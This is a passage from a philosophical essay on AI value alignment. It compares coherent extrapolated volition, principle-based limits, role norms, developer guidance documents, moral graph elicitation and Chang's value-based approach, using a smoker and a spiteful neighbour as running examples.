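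Changing people's preferences isn't always bad. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools and public health campaigns do it deliberately. They also review evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question or making a choice. In their view, designers have to judge how a system changes people's preferences over time, not just whether it satisfies their current ones.

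That judgement needs a standard, and if the standard is the viewer's own approval, the answer can depend on when the viewer is asked. After 1,000 videos, the viewer may be glad to have discovered political rants. Before the first one, the same person might have refused to let a feed cultivate that taste. The earlier answer has the advantage of predating the system's influence, but the viewer gives it without knowing what the new taste is like.

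## Proposals for correcting or replacing choices as the source of values

A viewer who came to enjoy political rants by watching a thousand videos would describe what they want differently before and after. Some writers on AI want a machine to work out what people would want under better conditions than either the viewer's earlier or later state. Others would limit what a machine may do with people's choices, or have it start from something other than choices.

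### Extrapolating what people would want

The most ambitious of these ideas is coherent extrapolated volition, which Dearnaley resorted to in the hard cases. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defines it as what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had developed further together. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his choice but would not get him the diamond.

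One fact is enough to correct Fred's choice. For harder questions, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligent machine with a model of each person's mind, perhaps from a complete brain readout. The machine would predict how people would change as they learned, reflected and argued with one another. He calls a prediction short-distance if the person would readily agree with it after hearing the explanation, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible.

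The man who smokes a packet a day is a short-distance case, since he already says he wants to stop. The wishes of a smoker who is content to smoke are harder to extrapolate. He might or might not quit if he knew more, and the outcome could depend on which facts he learned first. Where a prediction is this uncertain, Yudkowsky wants the machine to leave people's options open.

Yudkowsky's closest case to the woman with the lawyer is that of Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but the machine's scan of his mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on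 Arbital, a website Yudkowsky wrote for, gives a milder example in which someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, but would drop the campaign after seeing a printout of their own bitterness.

Fred and the campaigner have better motives that the machine can appeal to. The woman is content with her resentment, so extrapolation might leave it intact. The family's protection would then depend on the "coherent" requirement, that the machine act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposed requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and under that rule the family's opposition would probably block the closure. But later in the same essay he made such rules optional, because they might stop people from agreeing on better ones.

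Much depends on how the machine combines wishes that conflict. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one method. Suppose that people's extrapolated selves bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, one of them, picked at random, decides everything. Suppose also that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, that the other 99% would create a heaven for all, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, an ordinary person can expect

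$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The spiteful 1% can therefore demand the whole future in return for doing no harm. In Russell's model, many mild haters could outweigh one victim. Under this rule, a few extreme haters could hold everyone else to ransom. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough to reject the rule.

Arbital recommends the whole scheme only to builders who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated goal, and not for anyone's first advanced AI. Designers of current systems can use it at most as an ideal to approximate.

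### Limiting preferences with principles

Informed preferences can still be harmful, so Gabriel would let people direct an AI only within limits set by moral principles. His approach uses data including instructions, behaviour, evidence about well-being, and people's beliefs about right and wrong, and the principles determine which takes priority. One of his examples is Mill's harm principle, which holds that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics similarly require robots to obey human orders unless obeying would injure a human.

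The harm principle leaves the smoker free to smoke, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should fetch his cigarettes, because a right to be left alone doesn't include a right to assistance. Gabriel also suggests that AI should not act against people's interests, and he counts it as an advantage that such a system would not assist in self-harm. A designer who likes both limits has to decide which takes priority, because a machine that strictly followed the second would refuse the smoker's order, while one that followed only the harm principle could fill it.

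The woman's case is harder than it looks. Closing the bakery would cost the family their living, but so might a better bakery across the road. Mill accepted in *On Liberty* that people who win a fair competition profit from others' losses, and he thought society should step in only against means such as fraud or force. If the bakery really breaks the licensing rules, the woman may be entitled to object to it, however ugly her motive. Applying the harm principle therefore requires knowing which losses people have a right to be protected from, and a machine can't learn that from her choices or the family's.

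Gabriel looks for fair ways to select principles. He doesn't think designers should look for the one true moral theory and install it, because reasonable people would still disagree, and those who rejected the theory would be living under somebody else's values.

Human rights are one possible source, because people from many traditions accept them, though for different reasons. Rights against violence have wide support but give an AI little guidance in situations that don't involve violence. Rights to education or health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also considers published codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 of them found that they converge on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but interpret them very differently.

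Another method is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what social position or moral beliefs they will have. The woman would not know whether she was the resentful neighbour or the baker, so she would have good reason to reject a rule that let anyone use AI to ruin people out of spite. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might want it to benefit the worst off.

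The last method combines people's views by voting or with a formula. Kenneth Arrow and others have shown that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates at least one very mild condition. A formula that used ordinary preferences would also count the woman's spite again, unless somebody removed it first.

The veil of ignorance protects the family without relying on anyone's goodwill. But the method assumes that people are free and equal and that nobody should impose their values on anyone else. Gabriel openly starts from this assumption, and someone who rejected it would have no reason to use the method.

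### Norms for an AI's social role

A single set of principles may not suit every system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, as agreed by everyone with a stake in it. The AI would learn these standards from people's judgements about how a system in that role ought to behave. They criticize current training methods for not separating such judgements from overall preferences. An annotator asked which of two answers is more honest may well choose differently from one asked which is better.

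A system's role can settle which of the smoker's conflicting wishes it should serve, without anyone deciding which wish is really his. A shop's ordering system would sell cigarettes to an adult who asked for them, but a coaching app he had installed to help him quit would not point him to a cheaper brand. A general-purpose assistant falls somewhere in between, and for that case Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant.

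An AI working as a legal assistant might help the woman file a well-founded objection, as a human lawyer would for a client with a nasty motive, but it would not invent a rat infestation. The family could also help set the standard, since they have a stake in how such systems behave.

Existing roles are not always good, however. People expect some kinds of salespeople to exploit a customer's weaknesses, and a social media company may define the role of its feed as keeping people watching. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that the people affected have to agree to the role. Somebody still has to decide who those people are and how to weigh the company's wishes against theirs. General-purpose assistants are also too new to have a long professional tradition like those of law and medicine.

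### What companies tell their chatbots

Developers have begun to write such standards themselves. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it unless the person has said that they want to improve their own skills.

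OpenAI took a slightly different approach in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. If a conversation seems to be going against the user's broader long-term goals, the model should briefly mention this. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision.

Under OpenAI's rule, the user's choice after a warning is final, whereas Anthropic's test depends on what the user would choose on reflection, a choice they may never make. The difference may be small for a smoker who has mentioned that he wants to quit and then asks where to buy cheap cigarettes, since Anthropic also warns Claude against paternalism and moralising. It could matter more for someone who has a chatbot write every message to their partner and has never said whether they want to depend on it, because Claude would have to guess what this person would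 think on reflection.

Anthropic asks Claude to base that guess on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be a good presence in someone's life, as well as on the user's past behaviour. By that standard, flattering people and encouraging unhealthy habits are harmful. The standard comes from a moral tradition and can conflict with the thumbs-up ratings a developer collects. It mainly concerns the user's good, though, and both companies have separate rules for harm to other people, such as the family next door.

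Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to relying on written guidance in general, and list the Model Spec among their examples. They imagine a model that is instructed to be helpful and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts would do some of each. The instruction to be helpful doesn't determine which response the model should give, so the model relies on patterns in its training data. If developers add another principle, they can't predict how it will interact with the first.

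This objection is a good one against a list of adjectives, but it has less force against a long document that gives reasons and works through examples, as Anthropic's does. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because legal systems have precedents and procedures for interpreting general words. A company could add similar precedents and procedures for interpreting its own document.

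### Describing values explicitly

Edelman and colleagues prefer a structured description of what people value, which they call a thick model. They compare it to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. Preference data mix values such as love or responsibility with fads, social pressure and addiction, and a thick model is meant to separate them.

Their main working example is moral graph elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants describe what they would pay attention to in choosing a good reply, rather than voting on what she should do. A criterion counts as a value only if it isn't merely a means to something else. Some people began by wanting ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion, on biblical grounds.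 On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. An algorithm combines these judgements into a graph and picks out the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% said both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

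If an interviewer asked a smoker what matters to him when he decides how to spend a day, he might mention having enough breath to play football with his son. That counts as a value, but his craving for the next cigarette doesn't. A machine could then help him without estimating how strong the craving is.

The woman might reply that she attends to whether people get what they deserve, and that the family deserve to fail. The definition doesn't exclude this, because it isn't a means to anything else. Her value would be rejected only if other participants judged that she would be wiser to care about something different. They probably would, but they might not in a town where most people hated the family. The 89% figure shows that people accept the procedure, which matters a great deal in politics, but not that their judgements of wisdom are correct.

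Edelman and colleagues also warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell which values a person already held and which they accepted from the AI. The same problem applies to their own interviews. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### Using values themselves as inputs

*Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft by Ruth Chang (2025), argues that a machine should process values directly. (She is not the Chang who answered Kaplow and Shavell.) She objects to relying on corrected preferences, using the example of Adam, who always puts himself first. Even if designers correct his factual beliefs and logic and improve his imagination, he may still be a narcissist. They could also require him to respond to good reasons, but then human values would determine the result and his preferences would add nothing.

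Chang thinks current systems go wrong because they pursue something measurable instead of the value their designers care about. Amazon wanted to find the best job applicants but built a system that looked for people like its past successful employees. Most of those were men, so the system marked down applications that mentioned a women's chess club. Another system was meant to find the sickest patients but used predicted medical costs to do so. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified, because Black patients tended not to receive the same care unless they were much sicker.

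Chang's machine would work with judgements such as "Arun is a productive worker", made by reliable or expert speakers. It could also report that a choice is hard. Suppose a hiring committee compares Arun, who is very productive, with Bing, who is creative and good with colleagues. Neither is better overall, but they are not equal, since making Arun slightly more productive would not make him the better candidate. Chang calls such options "on a par". The machine would pass the decision to the committee, which might commit itself to productivity. The machine would then give productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and use the new weight in later cases. Predicting the committee's decision could not replace asking for it because, in Chang's view, the commitment itself makes productivity matter more to the firm.

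A machine of this kind would have judgements about the smoker's health and about the pleasure he gets from cigarettes. If he wants to stop, these may favour helping him quit. If he is content, a life with cigarettes and a life without them might be on a par, and the machine would hand the choice back to him. In the woman's case, its judgements would include that it is cruel to ruin a family for the pleasure of watching, so nobody would need to show that she is confused or impulsive.

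It is difficult to decide whose judgements are reliable. A manager who thinks that men make better colleagues would pass the same bias to the machine as a value judgement, and the woman's friends may say that the family deserved it. Chang specifies that the machine should process what a judgement claims, not the fact that somebody made it, so a false judgement would give the machine a false input.

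Chang traces the reliance on preferences to economics, where researchers needed something they could measure. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Nine in ten treated values as measurable, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. Most of the papers that used preferences from human raters did not report how many raters there were.

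These figures probably overstate how far the whole field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited four well-known works on training with human feedback, so the sample was likely to contain many papers about preferences. Some of their questions were also hard to answer consistently. Pairs of annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thick" or "thin".

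Their main criticism, which does not depend on the exact percentages, is that a preference between two answers leaves out the setting that gives a value its meaning. They quote the anthropologist David Graeber's suggestion that value is how people represent the importance of their actions to themselves, in a form that their society recognises. The smoker's cigarette at eleven o'clock may be his only chance to talk to a friend from another department. A machine that observed only the purchase would infer that he wanted nicotine, and if it helped him quit, it might also take away the conversation.

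That is a good reason to collect richer data. But an anthropologist could describe a long feud between the woman and the family just as richly, including the honour she would gain among her relatives by winning it. The description would help a machine understand what the closure means to her, but somebody would still have to decide whether the machine should help her.

### Where the standard for discarding choices comes from

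Edelman and colleagues observe that a preference ranking doesn't determine what counts as full information, or which conditions distort a choice. Even deciding what to ask people takes some prior idea of value. To learn whether a person has integrity, someone has to know to ask about a choice between honesty and kindness rather than one between tea and coffee. The alternatives have the same problem, because they need a view of who is wise, whose expertise counts or who has a stake in a role. Arbital concedes that even a phrase like "know more" seems value-laden.

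One reply is that people can set the standard themselves by choosing which of their later choices should count. A smoker does this when he asks a shopkeeper not to sell him cigarettes, and people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did it when they set limits on their phone use. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine would check whether a person wants a desire included in his volition before acting on it. This approach is attractive for people whose desires conflict, because it doesn't rely on anyone else's values.

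But higher-order wishes can be mistaken too. A young man whose parents taught him that loving other men is shameful may wish that he didn't, and may pay for treatment to change himself. Most people would now say that his wish, rather than his attraction, is the mistake. A machine would need a further standard to discard the wish, and if that standard came from a still higher wish, that wish could also be mistaken.

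In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) explains why this regress is a problem for any system that learns. Learning means correcting oneself by some measure of success. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because keeping the queen helped it win, but it never learned to value winning, which its designers had fixed as its goal. If a system revises a supposedly final goal by some standard, that standard was its final goal all along. Yudkowsky similarly writes of his own scheme that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." The programmers have to choose the first procedure for working out what people want, even if that procedure later replaces itself. He acknowledges that different starting procedures might lead to different results, each satisfactory by its own standards.

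Petersen thinks the regress can end with coherence, meaning how well a system's beliefs and goals fit together. With coherence as the fixed standard, the system can still learn what else to value, because a goal can start out vague and become more definite with experience. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, can be described as someone who always wanted happiness and learned that hoarding money was a poor way to get it. People settle such questions by adjusting whichever beliefs or desires fit worst with the rest, so no single one is decisive. Someone planning a wedding does much the same when moving guests between tables to seat as few as possible next to people they dislike.

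This is probably how people revise their aims, and it favours the smoker's wish to stop, which fits his hopes for his health and his plans for old age. But he could also make his attitudes fit together by giving up that wish. Petersen calls this kind of error "thinkful wishing", where a system changes its goals to match what it already has, as Aesop's fox did with the grapes. The woman's attitudes may already be coherent.

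Coherence may also fail to settle how much each value should weigh. Petersen discusses the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia, and invents scores for the two:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

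Petersen believes that people agonise over such choices because one combination really would be better for them. Chang would allow that the jobs might be on a par. In that case, Raiffa could have committed himself to one or drifted into it, but studying his preferences further would not have shown that it was the better job.

Appealing to what people would want on reflection also invites paternalism, because whoever speaks for a person's reflective self can overrule what the person actually wants. Yudkowsky takes this danger seriously when humans decide for each other. In his example, if a man named Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. He makes an exception for a superintelligence. If Fred ignores a warning and insists on a wish that will kill him, Yudkowsky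 sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting him.

The exception is only as reliable as the machine's predictions. Yudkowsky imagines a system that can read Fred's mind and knows far more than he does. A chatbot that has heard one side of a quarrel is not in a position to decide that a user would, on reflection, leave their partner. It is safer for such systems to follow Yudkowsky's rule for friends and act only on corrections that the person accepts after hearing the reasons. OpenAI's instruction to raise a concern once and then respect the user's decision is close to this rule. It would let a machine remind the smoker of his plan to quit but not hide his cigarettes.

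The rule gives the wrong answer for the woman, who would listen to the reasons and still want the bakery closed. Refusing to help her is for the family's sake rather than hers, so it isn't paternalism, and its justification can't depend on what she would accept on reflection. Gabriel's veil of ignorance offers a justification that applies to her whether or not she would accept it, but only by treating the family's claims as equal to her own, which she has never chosen to do.
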